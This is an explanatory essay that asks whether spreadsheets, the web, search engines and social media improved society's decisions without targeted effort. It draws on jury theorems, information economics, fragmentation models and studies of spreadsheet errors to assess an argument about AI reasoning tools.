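# Did Spreadsheets, Search Engines, the Web and Social Media Improve Society's Judgment?

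## The question, the technologies and the hopes attached to them

Spreadsheets, the World Wide Web, search engines and social media are *general information technologies*: tools that make it easier to get information or do calculations for many purposes, and that their makers did not design to improve judgment. Since 1979 they have spread from a few offices to billions of people. A shopkeeper can recompute a budget in a second, and a patient can read the same clinical trial as the doctor. This does not necessarily mean that companies, governments, professions and electorates now decide better. Researchers have usually had to study this question one tool and one kind of decision at a time.

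Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi argues that advanced AI may force societies to settle in months what once took years, and that AI tools for checking facts, forecasting, negotiating and verifying agreements could help them cope. Qureshi wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, and recommends only that perhaps a few hundred people work on such tools. Qureshi also considers the objection that "These technologies might be developed by default anyway." AI companies are racing to build models that excel at complex reasoning, and customers will pay for products that do valuable tasks, possibly including some on Qureshi's list. People may therefore build the tools to make money, and anyone who wants to do good could work on something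 else. The broader form of this objection is the *default argument*, which claims that general AI progress and ordinary market demand will supply good reasoning tools without targeted effort.

Qureshi partly agrees, since work the market already rewards probably adds less. But the tools might arrive only after artificial general intelligence, too late to help avert a catastrophe. The market also will not pay for all of them. Traders will buy price forecasts, but far fewer customers want other forecasts or tools for reasoning about ethics.

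Both replies concern which tools will exist, and when. To reassure anyone about society's judgment, the default argument must also show that people will decide better once they have the tools. Qureshi bases that step on the rule of thumb that helping people understand the world and coordinate usually does good so long as most of them mean well. Earlier technologies are the obvious place to look for firmer evidence, because commercial demand spread them widely and few of the people who spread them planned to improve decisions. They support the default argument if judgment improved anyway, and count against it if access grew but judgment did not improve. This treats them as a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out.

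### Four technologies and what each made cheaper

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote it for the Apple II. On paper, anyone who changed one figure in a financial plan had to recalculate by hand every figure that depended on it. VisiCalc recalculated them immediately, so people could try different assumptions with little effort.

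Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and it became available to the public in 1991. It made it almost free to publish a document or to fetch one from the other side of the world. But the web had no catalogue, so readers had little chance of finding a page unless they already knew where it was.

Search engines made information easier to find. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, and their ranking method treated links to a page as a sign of its importance. Not all specialists had expected this. In *Are We Smarter Yet?* (2006), a former member of Project Xanadu, Ted Nelson's long-running attempt to build a worldwide library of linked documents, recalled arguing around 1990 that search engines were impossible because each would need disk space in proportion to everything everyone else stored. The same person had argued that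 advertising could never pay for such a system because fraudulent clicks and ad-blocking would defeat it.

Mass social media followed, with Facebook in 2004 and Twitter in 2006. They made it cheap to reach an audience without owning a newspaper or even a website, and easy to learn what friends and strangers were reading. Advertising pays for most of social media too.

### What people hoped for

The engineer Vannevar Bush coordinated American wartime science, and as the war ended he turned to the problem of finding things in the growing body of research. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) proposed the memex, a desk-sized machine in which a person would store books, records and letters on microfilm and consult them quickly. He called it a supplement to memory. The owner could also link documents, leaving a trail that others might follow. In *As We Will Think*, Nelson (1972) complained that later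 readers had mistaken this for a proposal about information retrieval, when Bush had rejected indexing and described a new kind of interwoven document. On either reading, the memex was meant to help people find and connect what they or others already knew. Bush hoped it would improve people's judgment, but it had no way to test whether a trail led to a sensible conclusion.

Douglas Engelbart took on a wider task in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He looked for ways to directly help people understand complex situations, pick out the factors that matter and solve problems. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined success as an increase in a person's capability to do these things, which could mean understanding sooner or better. The computer was one part of the system he wanted to design, along with a trained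 person, a language, other tools and a method of working. He expected to improve all of these together. One example in the report is a user who sets out an argument as separate statements and links each conclusion to the statements that support it. Engelbart is now famous for the computer mouse. *A Vision for Humanity*, a page on the website devoted to his work, notes that most of his awards honour the technology, although it was not the main focus of his research.

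K. Eric Drexler, better known for his ideas on nanotechnology, gave the most specific account of how linked text might improve a society's beliefs. Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), divides the growth of knowledge into the generation of ideas, their spread and their testing. Paper, he argues, manages the first two fairly well and the third badly. A refutation is just one more publication, and a reader who meets the mistaken claim years later will probably never come across it. He expected *hypertext*, Nelson's word for text that links join in many directions, to repair this in several ways:

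- Links would work in both directions, so that anyone reading a claim could call up the criticism of it.
- Authors could revise a text and label the old version "retracted", while the system kept the earlier versions on record.
- Readers would set their own filters, for instance to show only established publishers, or only what people they respected had recommended.
- "Fact forums", in which opponents argue over a factual question under agreed rules, would distil the wider debate.

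Drexler predicted that open publishing would produce "even greater heaps of utter garbage", including advertising, ranting and lies, and did not expect it to raise the average quality of what people wrote. He relied on the filters and the attached criticism to deal with the garbage. He thought readers would still judge imperfectly, but faster and better than before. Some people took the promise seriously. Rob Jellinghaus, who had an e-mail address at Xanadu, signed his messages with a line credited to the book, which advised anyone who saw a lie spreading or a bad decision being made to think of hypertext.

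In 1994 Al Gore, then Vice President of the United States, expressed a similar hope at a telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires (Gore, 1994). He asked the delegates to help create a "Global Information Infrastructure", a network of networks that would reach the smallest village and that private companies could largely build. Most of the speech is about investment, regulation and growth, but Gore also compared democracy to a parallel computer, which solves a large problem by having each of its many processors solve a piece. In a democracy, he argued, citizens obtain the information they need, reach their own conclusions, and cast votes that are combined with those of millions of others. He foresaw "a new Athenian Age of democracy".

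The comparison assumes that citizens draw sound conclusions from what they read and that elections combine those conclusions well, the two assumptions that most need support. A processor gets its piece right because an engineer designed it to, and an engineer also designed the procedure that combines the pieces. A cheaper network does not by itself make either assumption true. Gore did see that cables would not be enough. He counted teaching people to use the network as part of universal access, and said that market forces alone should not determine how far the network reached.

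### What the web left out

The web resembles these plans but fulfils only part of them. It delivered fast access to linked documents, which is most of what Bush had asked for, but left out much of what Engelbart and Drexler had intended to improve judgment. Web links run one way, so a page doesn't show which pages criticise it. The web's design doesn't require publishers to keep old versions or mark retractions. The standard also omitted fact forums, Engelbart's method and training, and comments on single sentences. Drexler's later paper on hypertext publishing called for such comments, according to a summary by Tom Breeden. In Drexler's terms, the web made ideas easier to produce and spread, the two things paper already did fairly well, but did much less to help test them.

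The reasons had little to do with people weighing up the designs and rejecting them. By its own account, Project Xanadu had a design for comments, comparison, versions and links but could not deliver the software in time, and the web took its niche. CritLink, a later experiment, added two-way links and detailed annotation to the ordinary web. According to a note that *Are We Smarter Yet?* reproduces, it worked technically and many people tried it, but too few kept using it to justify its upkeep. The reason given in the note is that it was hard to use, which a better product might have fixed. The case shows that a working tool can fail to keep enough users to survive, but it is only one project, described by someone who sympathised with its aims, and it cannot show that people do not want tools for criticism.

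Some of the missing parts came back in altered form. Google's use of links as endorsements resembles Drexler's idea that readers would find good material through other people's recommendations, but Google applies one ranking method to everyone instead of letting readers choose whom to trust, as Drexler wanted. It is also unclear whether Drexler's plan would have worked as intended, because it would have paid authors royalties whenever anyone read them, and such royalties reward popular nonsense as readily as advertising does.

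### What "without targeted effort" means

*Targeted effort* is work meant to improve judgment itself, such as training, feedback, rules of procedure or a purpose-built tool. Examples include a course that teaches analysts to estimate probabilities and a rule that a second person must check every spreadsheet before the board sees it. *Complementary investment*, by contrast, is the training, reorganisation and new procedures that a technology needs before it produces benefits. A firm that teaches its clerks to use a spreadsheet and then closes the typing pool has made a complementary investment, even if its only aim was to save wages.

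Almost no technology has spread without some targeted effort to improve judgment. Search engineers try to rank reliable pages above unreliable ones, partly because users come back to a search engine that does. Schools teach pupils to check sources. Wikipedia runs on the ordinary web, but its volunteers follow rules about evidence. "Without targeted effort" is therefore a matter of degree. It describes cases in which people took up a tool mainly for other purposes and nobody added much of a programme for deciding better. This makes it harder to tell how much a technology itself helped. For example, if a hospital buys access to an online medical database and introduces a checklist in the same year, an improvement in its diagnoses is weak evidence about the effect of the database alone.

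### Access, knowledge and two kinds of decision quality

Arguments about information technology often slide from one of four things to another. Consider parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against measles.

*Access* is being able to obtain information or computation, whether or not one uses it. Parents with a phone have access to the health ministry's advice, the trials behind it and many pages claiming that the measles vaccine is dangerous. *Knowledge* is the correct beliefs they form, for example about how often measles leads to pneumonia and how often the vaccine causes a serious reaction. A parent can have full access and no knowledge because they never looked or looked in the wrong place.

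*Decision quality* is how well a choice serves the decider's aims given what could have been known, judged by a stated standard such as accuracy or cost. A good decision can therefore have a bad outcome, as when a vaccinated child suffers a very rare reaction that nobody could have foreseen. Decision quality also differs from knowledge. Parents who know nothing about measles decide well if they follow the nurse's advice, and parents who score highly on a quiz about vaccines may still put off the appointment until an outbreak arrives.

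*Collective decision quality* is the decision quality of a group, market, organisation or electorate, and it can differ from that of the members. For example, measles stops spreading only when roughly 95 per cent of people are immune. In a town above that level, a couple who care only about their own child might reason that the neighbours' children already protect theirs, and for the moment they could be nearly right. If many couples reason this way, the town loses its protection, even though each of them was well informed. *Aggregation* is the step that turns many people's judgments into one price, vote, ranking or policy. Here the town's coverage is the sum of private choices. A vote on compulsory vaccination would aggregate the same beliefs differently and might produce a different level of protection.

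### Why every result uses a proxy

Researchers cannot measure a society's judgment directly. People disagree about what their society should aim at, so they also disagree about which decisions were good. Luck affects outcomes, so a decision's result is an unreliable guide to its quality, and there is no otherwise identical world without the web to compare with ours. Researchers therefore use a *proxy measure*, something they can measure in place of decision quality. They count wrong cells in a spreadsheet, score answers to factual questions, compare forecasts with events, or check diagnoses against a later test.

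Each proxy can change without a change in what it represents. Voters may learn the names of more ministers and vote as before. Inflation forecasts may improve because inflation has become steadier. A proxy may also miss a real gain, as when people stop memorising facts they can look up in seconds and make decisions that are no worse.

A study's method limits the proxies it can use. A laboratory experiment can score each decision against a known right answer, but it usually covers one sitting and an artificial task. In field trials, researchers give some people a technology or take it away, then observe their ordinary lives over weeks or months. A *roll-out study* compares places or people that a technology reached earlier with those it reached later. It can detect effects on markets or elections that no experiment could produce, provided that the early group was not already changing differently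 from the later one. Long-run records cover decades, but much besides the technology changed in that time.

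## Why cheaper information may or may not improve decisions

Suppose a river town has to decide whether to raise its flood wall, and the council puts detailed flood maps online. Several things must happen before the maps lead to a better decision:

1. Residents need *access* to the maps.
2. They have to give them some *attention*, which means not reading something else.
3. They need *understanding*. A "hundred-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of happening every year, which comes to about 26 per cent over a thirty-year mortgage.
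4. They need some *willingness to change their minds*, especially if their own house has never flooded.
5. Each resident makes a *choice* about how to vote on the wall and the tax that would pay for it.
6. *Aggregation* turns the votes into one decision.
7. The town takes *action* by building what it approved.

A technology that improves one link in this chain helps only if that link was limiting the result. A doctor who can get fifty relevant papers a week but has time to read only five gains nothing from access to five hundred, unless the tool also picks out a better five.

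In practice, wider access to information often helps a little even when few people act on it. Suppose 60 per cent of households can see the map, and one in twenty of those changes its plans. That is 3 per cent of all households. Universal access would raise the figure to 5 per cent. If access stayed the same but a clearer map led half of the households that can see it to change their plans, the figure would rise to 30 per cent.

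The link that most limits decisions also changes over time and between places. In a village with no library or telephone, that link is probably access, so the first cheap phone may help a great deal. A faster phone ten years later may do very little, because by then people are short of time or don't understand what they find. Spreadsheets, the web, search engines and social media mainly affect access, attention and the arithmetic part of understanding, and they don't change how an election counts votes.

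### The case for expecting better decisions

The simplest optimistic argument comes from the economics of search. Buyers rarely know every price, so they collect quotes until one more would cost more than they expect it to save. Suppose shops charge between £400 and £600 for the same refrigerator, with every price in that range equally likely. On average the lowest of n quotes is 400 + 200/(n + 1) pounds, which is £500 for one quote, £467 for two and £450 for three. A fourth would save only another £10. If each visit to a shop costs £15 in time and bus fares, the buyer should stop at three. If a website cuts the cost of a quote to £1, the buyer should collect thirteen, and the expected price falls to about £414. Expensive shops then lose customers unless they cut their prices, so people who never compare may benefit too. Economists were later able to test this reasoning on real prices when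 mobile phones reached fish markets.

The economist Friedrich Hayek asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) how a society can best use knowledge that is "initially dispersed among all the people". One person knows of a half-empty ship and another knows that a mine is running out, and no planning office could collect all such facts in time. Prices summarize much of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to find out whether a mine has closed or someone has invented a new use for tin. Dourado points out, in a commentary with the same title as Hayek's, that a summary of other people's knowledge can leave out many of the reasons. Hayek's argument suggests that cheaper communication should improve decisions, because prices would reflect scarcity sooner and reach more people. It gives much less reason for optimism about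 posts, ratings or votes than about prices, which people back with their own money.

The optimistic argument about votes rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. There are two options, one of them correct by some standard that doesn't depend on the vote. Each of n voters, where n is odd, has the same probability p of choosing correctly. This p is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right is then:

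P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which a majority is right. As the group grows, P rises toward 1.

The theorem suggests that if the internet taught each voter a little, the electorate's judgment might improve a lot. With 101 voters, raising each voter's chance of being right from 51 to 60 per cent raises the majority's chance from about 58 to about 98 per cent. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

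### How a shared medium can make the majority worse

The 98 per cent depends heavily on independence. Suppose the 101 voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, all start to get their views from a shared medium. It raises each person's accuracy to 65 per cent, but it carries only five independent sources, and each voter simply follows one of them. The formula now applies to five sources instead of 101 voters:

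- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² = 0.3364.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 = 0.3124.
- All five are right with probability 0.65⁵ = 0.1160.

These add up to 0.7648, so the majority is right about 76 per cent of the time. Every voter is more accurate than before, yet the electorate now chooses wrongly in about 24 cases out of 100 instead of 2.

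If the voters had reached 65 per cent accuracy and stayed independent, the majority would have been right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If they had relied on five sources with no gain in accuracy, it would have been right about 68 per cent of the time. The extra accuracy helps in either case, but it is too small to make up for the lost independence. Each of the five sources would have to be right about 86 per cent of the time to match the original electorate.

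The example depends on strong assumptions, including that the five sources have roughly equal followings and make independent mistakes. If more than half the voters followed one source, the majority would be right only 65 per cent of the time. The same would happen if a single AI system advised everyone. Real voters also keep some knowledge of their own, which would make the majority right more often. Perhaps most importantly, voters were never as independent as they are at the start of the example. People who once relied on one local newspaper may have gained independent sources when the web arrived. The example therefore shows that individuals can improve while their collective decision gets worse, but not how often this happens.

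A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters who saw the same misleading evidence will still tend to make the same mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for this. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit set by the shared evidence. If that evidence points the right way in 80 per cent of cases and misleads people in the rest, no number of voters will raise the majority's accuracy above 80 per cent. A medium can therefore help in two ways, by improving the evidence that everyone sees or by adding evidence that some of them would otherwise have missed. Discussion can add such evidence, and according to the encyclopedia it usually improves individual judgments, although groups sometimes spread errors by talking.

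### Why people may not use what they can get

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his research on how organisations decide, doubted that access to information would remain the main difficulty. Just as more rabbits make lettuce scarce, Simon (1971) argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a blog post that reprints parts of the essay, includes his advice to count reading time as part of a newspaper's cost. If a paper costs £3 and takes forty minutes to read, and the reader values an hour at £15, the reading time is worth £10. Making the paper free would cut the total cost only from £13 to £10.

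Simon concluded from this that a computer or a new department saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. Search engines do well by this standard because they reduce billions of pages to a short list. Social media feeds also leave out far more than they show, so their value depends on what they select. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, most platforms favour posts that they expect people to like, share, answer or keep watching, because they use these reactions as proxies for their commercial goals. The essay cites studies suggesting that negative, divisive and false posts attract more of these reactions. However, according to the essay, there is no decisive evidence on whether such ranking makes people's beliefs less accurate. Simon thought that common sense protected people from the worst. His father had taught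 him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, so that he had until the next day to find the flaw in the argument.

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that it can be sensible for a voter to remain uninformed, which is now called *rational ignorance*. Suppose the better candidate would be worth £1,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Choosing correctly is then worth a tenth of a penny to that voter. An hour of the voter's time is worth far more than this, even if everything worth reading is free. Someone who spends an hour comparing refrigerators, by contrast, gets the full benefit of a better choice, because that choice alone determines which refrigerator they get.

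Downs's argument is much weaker if voters care about other people. If the better candidate is worth £100 to each of 50 million citizens, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth £5,000 to the country, and a public-spirited voter has good reason to read. Many people also follow politics out of duty or because they enjoy it. But people who read for enjoyment may not choose the most accurate sources, just as football fans can read about their team every day without becoming impartial. The argument probably explains why voters don't check things carefully better than it explains why some of them read so much.

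*Motivated reasoning* means reaching the conclusion one wants by judging unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Abundant information can make this easier. Suppose one article in five supports a mistaken belief, and a believer keeps reading until they find one. With three articles available, the chance of finding support is about 49 per cent. With thirty, it is over 99 per cent. The same thirty articles would also let the believer discover the mistake, so greater access helps both those who want to test a belief and those who want to defend it. Motivated reasoning is hard to tell from reasonable caution, because someone with good grounds for a belief should not abandon it after reading one opposing article. The effect should be smaller when mistakes are expensive, as for a farmer who badly wants to believe in a new fertiliser but will see the harvest and lose money if it is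 poor.

Finally, anything that makes true claims cheaper to publish does the same for false ones, and may even favour them. Suppose printing and distributing a pamphlet once cost £1,000, and checking its facts cost £200. A careful author then paid only 20 per cent more than a careless one. If publishing becomes free, the careful author still pays £200 and the careless author pays nothing. More material can also make it harder for people to find what they need. *Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997) mentions an abduction case in which an online request for information produced too many false leads when time was short.

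Corrections also become cheaper to publish, but people may continue to rely on a claim after someone has debunked it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles and found that greater use of the internet and social media generally went together with both more exposure to misinformation and more political knowledge. These are associations, and they vary between countries and measures, but they fit the idea that cheap publishing spreads both truth and falsehood.

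### Whether better connections bring people together

Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, then at the MIT Sloan School of Management, questioned the common expectation that the internet would create a "global village". In their model, each person knows different amounts about different topics and can keep in touch with only a limited number of others. One index measures how similar two people's knowledge is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another measures fragmentation, from 0 when everybody belongs to every community to 1 when no two communities share a member.

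If people could keep up with any number of contacts, connecting everyone would make their knowledge identical and reduce fragmentation to 0. But connecting everyone can increase fragmentation when contacts are limited and people prefer others like themselves. In one example, twelve people of three types begin in mixed local groups, with an average similarity of 0.77 and a fragmentation index of 0.35. Once they can reach anyone, they find others of their own type, so similarity falls to 0.27 and fragmentation rises to 1. Giving people 50 per cent more contacts doesn't reduce fragmentation if the extra contacts are also people like themselves.

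Fragmentation increases whenever people choose contacts who are less varied than their neighbours, even if the preference is mild, and decreases when they want more variety than the neighbourhood offers. *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 2005), the published version of the model, concluded that as the technology improves, preferences become the main influence on where communities divide.

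The model tracks who shares knowledge with whom, but it doesn't measure whether they are right. Fragmentation may be useful for some purposes. The 1997 paper cites evidence that oceanographers who conferred electronically wrote more papers. But it also describes how Fischer Black and Myron Scholes recognised their formula for pricing options as a physics equation for heat transfer, a connection they might have missed with a narrower circle of contacts. In Condorcet's terms, the mistakes of communities that never talk to each other might be more independent. The model therefore gives a good reason not to assume that connection will integrate a society, but it can't show that a divided society makes worse decisions.

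In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) addressed that question more directly by simulating groups in which one of two answers is true. Each group has 100 members, and in the main version each member begins with one piece of evidence. Each piece has a known probability of pointing to the true answer, which averages only 59 per cent, so a sizeable minority start with the wrong belief by chance. The members then exchange evidence honestly and revise their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

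The researchers varied *homophily*, the tendency to talk to people with similar beliefs, and *capacity*, the number of pieces of evidence one member can pass to another in a meeting. Members pass on their best evidence for each answer in proportion to how strongly they believe that answer, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of an answer sends mostly evidence for it.

High capacity worked very well when members met regardless of their beliefs. Evidence spread through the whole group, and beliefs converged on the truth. But when members tended to meet people who shared their beliefs (high homophily), high capacity split the group into two camps and gave the worst results of any combination. The people who started with the wrong belief suffered most. Low capacity gave moderate results whether homophily was high or low. Capacity matters because one piece of evidence of average quality moves an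 undecided person to 59 per cent confidence, while five pieces that all point the same way move that person to about 86 per cent. If all five point to the wrong answer, the person becomes more likely to seek out others who share the mistake and to send them evidence for it.

"Disrupts" in the title slightly overstates the result. Averaged over all the settings, higher capacity improved the group's beliefs, and even the worst combination usually left people somewhat better informed than at the start. The harm is that the group learned less than it could have. This result also depends on the simulated people applying Bayes' rule to each piece of evidence at face value, without allowing for the fact that a like-minded person selected it. A more sophisticated reasoner would discount evidence from a one-sided sender and consider what the sender had left out. Real people often fail to do this,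 so the assumption may be realistic, but the simulated people are not ideal reasoners in every respect.

Stein and colleagues found similar patterns when members broadcast to many others, shared only evidence for their own side, or distrusted outsiders. The effect was weaker when the evidence was better. The simulation covers only questions with two possible answers and contains no data on real networks, so how much it matters in practice depends on how strongly people sort themselves by belief. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, researchers widely dispute the popular claim that social media encloses people in echo chambers.

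### Where the theories predict gains

Hayek and Downs can both be right, since they describe people in very different positions. A fisherman who sails to the wrong port finds out the same day and loses his own money. A voter who supports a harmful tariff may never learn what it did, and would have paid almost the same if he had voted the other way. Together, the theories predict that cheaper information will improve decisions where feedback is quick and people bear the consequences of their own mistakes, and do little where neither is true.

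Feedback helps people understand information and makes wishful beliefs harder to keep. It also shows people which sources have misled them, which partly addresses the problem of falsehoods being easy to produce. People who bear the consequences of their mistakes have a reason to give information their attention. Market prices add a further advantage, because traders who notice a mistake can profit by correcting it, whereas a voter who notices one still has only one vote.

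When only one of the conditions holds, the prediction is less clear. People who save for a pension lose money if they choose badly, but may not find out for thirty years. Television pundits can see within days that a forecast was wrong, but may lose nothing. In such cases, cheaper information might help people who already want to be accurate and have little effect on everyone else.

The prediction could fail in either direction. If voters made much better choices soon after the internet reached them, Downs's argument would look exaggerated. If traders who gained access to distant prices kept sending goods to the wrong markets, Hayek's would look doubtful. Spreadsheets are a harder case because a firm bears the losses from its own bad calculations but may not notice them for years, since a wrong formula usually produces a plausible number. The theories therefore predict that spreadsheets will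 produce many more calculations, and that errors will persist wherever nobody checks the answer against something else.

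## Spreadsheets: laboratory tests, audits and documented failures

Spreadsheets made recalculation almost effortless, so a baker who wonders whether she can afford a second shop can try fifty possible rents in a morning, then change the interest rate and the price of flour. Changing an assumption to see how the result changes is called *what-if analysis*.

It could improve her decision by showing, for example, that the plan fails if the rent is slightly higher than the landlord's first offer, or that the interest rate hardly matters. But the spreadsheet only works out the consequences of the formulas she typed. If she has wrongly assumed that the new shop won't take customers from the old one, all fifty results will share that mistake. Researchers have therefore studied both whether what-if analysis leads to better choices and whether the numbers in spreadsheets are right.

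### What-if analysis and confidence

Davis, Kottemann and Remus, in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, had people schedule production in a simulated business. What-if analysis improved performance for about half of them and worsened it for the rest, yet all but one believed that it had helped. They kept believing this even when their results showed that they did worse with it. The researchers suggested that trying out options gives people an *illusion of control*, which makes them overestimate the benefit of the analysis. Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, again found that people overrated the help they got from a computer.

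If the theories in the previous section are right, feedback should have corrected this belief. Perhaps people blamed their poor results on bad luck, or trusted the feeling of having been thorough.

Another experiment, *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, had people manage a company's liquid assets for 24 periods. Everyone could see graphs of the assets' performance, and half also had an optional what-if tool. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in performance or confidence. But the best-performing and worst-performing quarters of the people with the tool were both significantly more confident than the matching quarters of the other group. This extra confidence was not justified for the worst performers, though it may have been for the best.

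Some experiments with *decision support systems*, programs that help people analyse a decision, had better results. *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (Sharda, Barr and McDonnell, 1988) followed teams of three through an eight-week business game in two sections of a business strategy course. The teams in the section with a decision support system did better than those in the section without one. However, one section may have had better students or a better term, which weakens the comparison. *The Impact of Decision Support Systems* (Affisco and Chanin, 1990) gave small groups two programs for planning production in another business game, and found that the programs improved the groups' decisions in the second year of play.

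*Decision support systems effectiveness in marketing resource allocation decisions* describes an experiment in which people decided how to divide up sales effort and which customers to target. Those who had a high-quality system with a built-in model of the problem made objectively better decisions than those who had only Excel, but they did not necessarily feel that they had decided better.

These results can all be true, because the tools did different things. A what-if tool shows what follows from the user's own options and assumptions. The marketing system also contained a specialist's model of the problem, which could make up for some of what the user didn't know. Playing a game in teams for weeks may also help, because members can argue with each other and learn which of their assumptions were wrong. The results also depend on what people do with the effort they save. Someone who can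 now compare three plans in a minute instead of an hour is likely to make a better decision if they go on to compare many more plans, but not if they just stop sooner.

People's beliefs about the tools also matter for the default argument. Participants overrated what-if analysis, which helped only some of them, and underrated a marketing system that did help. If customers buy the tools that make them feel they are deciding well, the market may reward confidence more than accuracy. These were small experiments on simulated businesses, but later experiments with web searches found a related kind of overconfidence.

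### How a small error rate spoils a large model

The *cell error rate* is the proportion of formulas that are wrong. Another common measure is the share of spreadsheets with at least one error. The two can differ widely for the same files, because a single wrong formula makes a whole file count as faulty.

Suppose a budget has 200 separately written formulas, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the budget has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. With n formulas and a cell error rate of e, the general formula is:

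P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At the same 1 per cent rate, a model with ten formulas has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, and a model with 1,000 is almost certain to contain one. A 1,000-formula model would have an even chance of being error-free only if the rate fell to about one error in 1,400 formulas. The Register's *Buggy spreadsheets* (2006) quotes a similar calculation, in which models with 150 to 350 unique formulas have a 78 to 97 per cent chance of containing an error. Counting only unique formulas matters because a formula written once and copied down 500 rows is closer to one opportunity for a mistake than to 500.

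In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii combines 14 experiments in which a total of 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, they got 3.9 per cent of cells wrong. This is not much worse than the error rate of professional programmers, who made errors in between 1.9 and 3.7 per cent of lines in four large collections of industrial code inspections. Panko concludes that people, not spreadsheet programs, are prone to error.

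*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reviewed earlier experiments, most of which used spreadsheets of only 25 to 50 cells. Even so, 51 per cent of the spreadsheets contained an error. The experimenters set word problems with known solutions, so they could find every mistake. Experience made less difference than one might expect. In one experiment, 35 per cent of the undergraduates made an error, compared with 24 per cent of business students who had spent at least 250 hours developing spreadsheets. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people.

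People also underestimated how often they made errors. In another experiment that Panko describes, the typical participant put the chance of having made an error at 10 per cent, but 86 per cent of participants had made one. When the experimenters then told the class that only 14 per cent had succeeded and asked who thought they had, well over half raised their hands.

Working in groups sometimes reduced errors. In one experiment, 86 per cent of people working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27 per cent of groups of three. But in an earlier experiment, pairs did about as well as individuals, and groups of four did only modestly better. The experiments included only 15 groups of three and 11 groups of four.

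### What audits found in working spreadsheets

Laboratory error rates may be a poor guide to those in offices, where people know their own business and have longer to notice mistakes. Powell, Baker and Lawson, in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008), warned against uncritically using laboratory error rates to infer the rates in organisations' own spreadsheets. The three researchers, at Dartmouth College, also audited spreadsheets themselves. They examined 50 workbooks without talking to the people who had built them for *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009). In a separate study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007), they checked 25 more with the developers' help.

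The table compares these audits with others that Panko collected.

| Audit | What counted as an error | Spreadsheets | Share with an error | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audits from 1992, in Panko's review of 2000 | Only errors that meant more tax was due | 273 | 11% | Not reported |
| Intensive inspections, in Panko's review of 2016 | Varied | 85 | 94% | Reported for few |
| Powell and colleagues, without developers | Wrong results and risky practices | 50 | 94% | 1.79% |
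| The same 50 workbooks | Wrong results only | 50 | 86% | 0.87% |
| Powell and colleagues, with developers | Errors confirmed after discussion | 25 | 64% | Not reported |

The claim that 94 per cent of spreadsheets contain errors is true of some audits, but the figure depends heavily on what the auditors counted. When Panko combined all the field audits available in 2000, the figure was only 24 per cent, mostly because of the 273 tax cases. Panko plausibly argues that most older audits used methods that would miss a majority of errors. But the tax auditors also used a standard closer to decision quality, because they counted an error only if it changed what someone had to pay. They ignored errors in the other direction, so even their figure leaves out some costly mistakes.

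Powell and colleagues also showed that a well-known estimate of the cell error rate was probably too high. In 2005 Panko estimated the rate at 5.2 per cent, using 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of these came from a study in which auditors raised "issues" about 6.9 per cent of cells in the first version of each model. Nobody knows how many of those issues were errors, and the developers revised their models six times on average before finishing them. Without that study the rate falls to 1.3 per cent, close to the rate Powell and colleagues found in their own work.

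An average rate also doesn't show how unevenly errors occur. The 50 workbooks contained 281 instances of wrong results, or between five and six each on average. If each instance had been equally likely to fall in any workbook, fewer than one workbook in 200 would have had none, but seven of the 50 had none. This must be partly because some workbooks were much bigger than others, but some authors were probably also more careful. In the worst workbook, 28 per cent of formulas had an error or a risky practice. The calculation for the 200-formula budget therefore probably overstates the danger for a careful author and understates it for a careless one.

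### How often errors change a decision

Powell and colleagues discussed 381 suspicious items with the spreadsheets' developers and found that 117 were errors. An outsider who counted every suspicious item as an error would have reported more than three times as many. But the developers were discussing their own work, and may have persuaded the auditors that some real errors were harmless.

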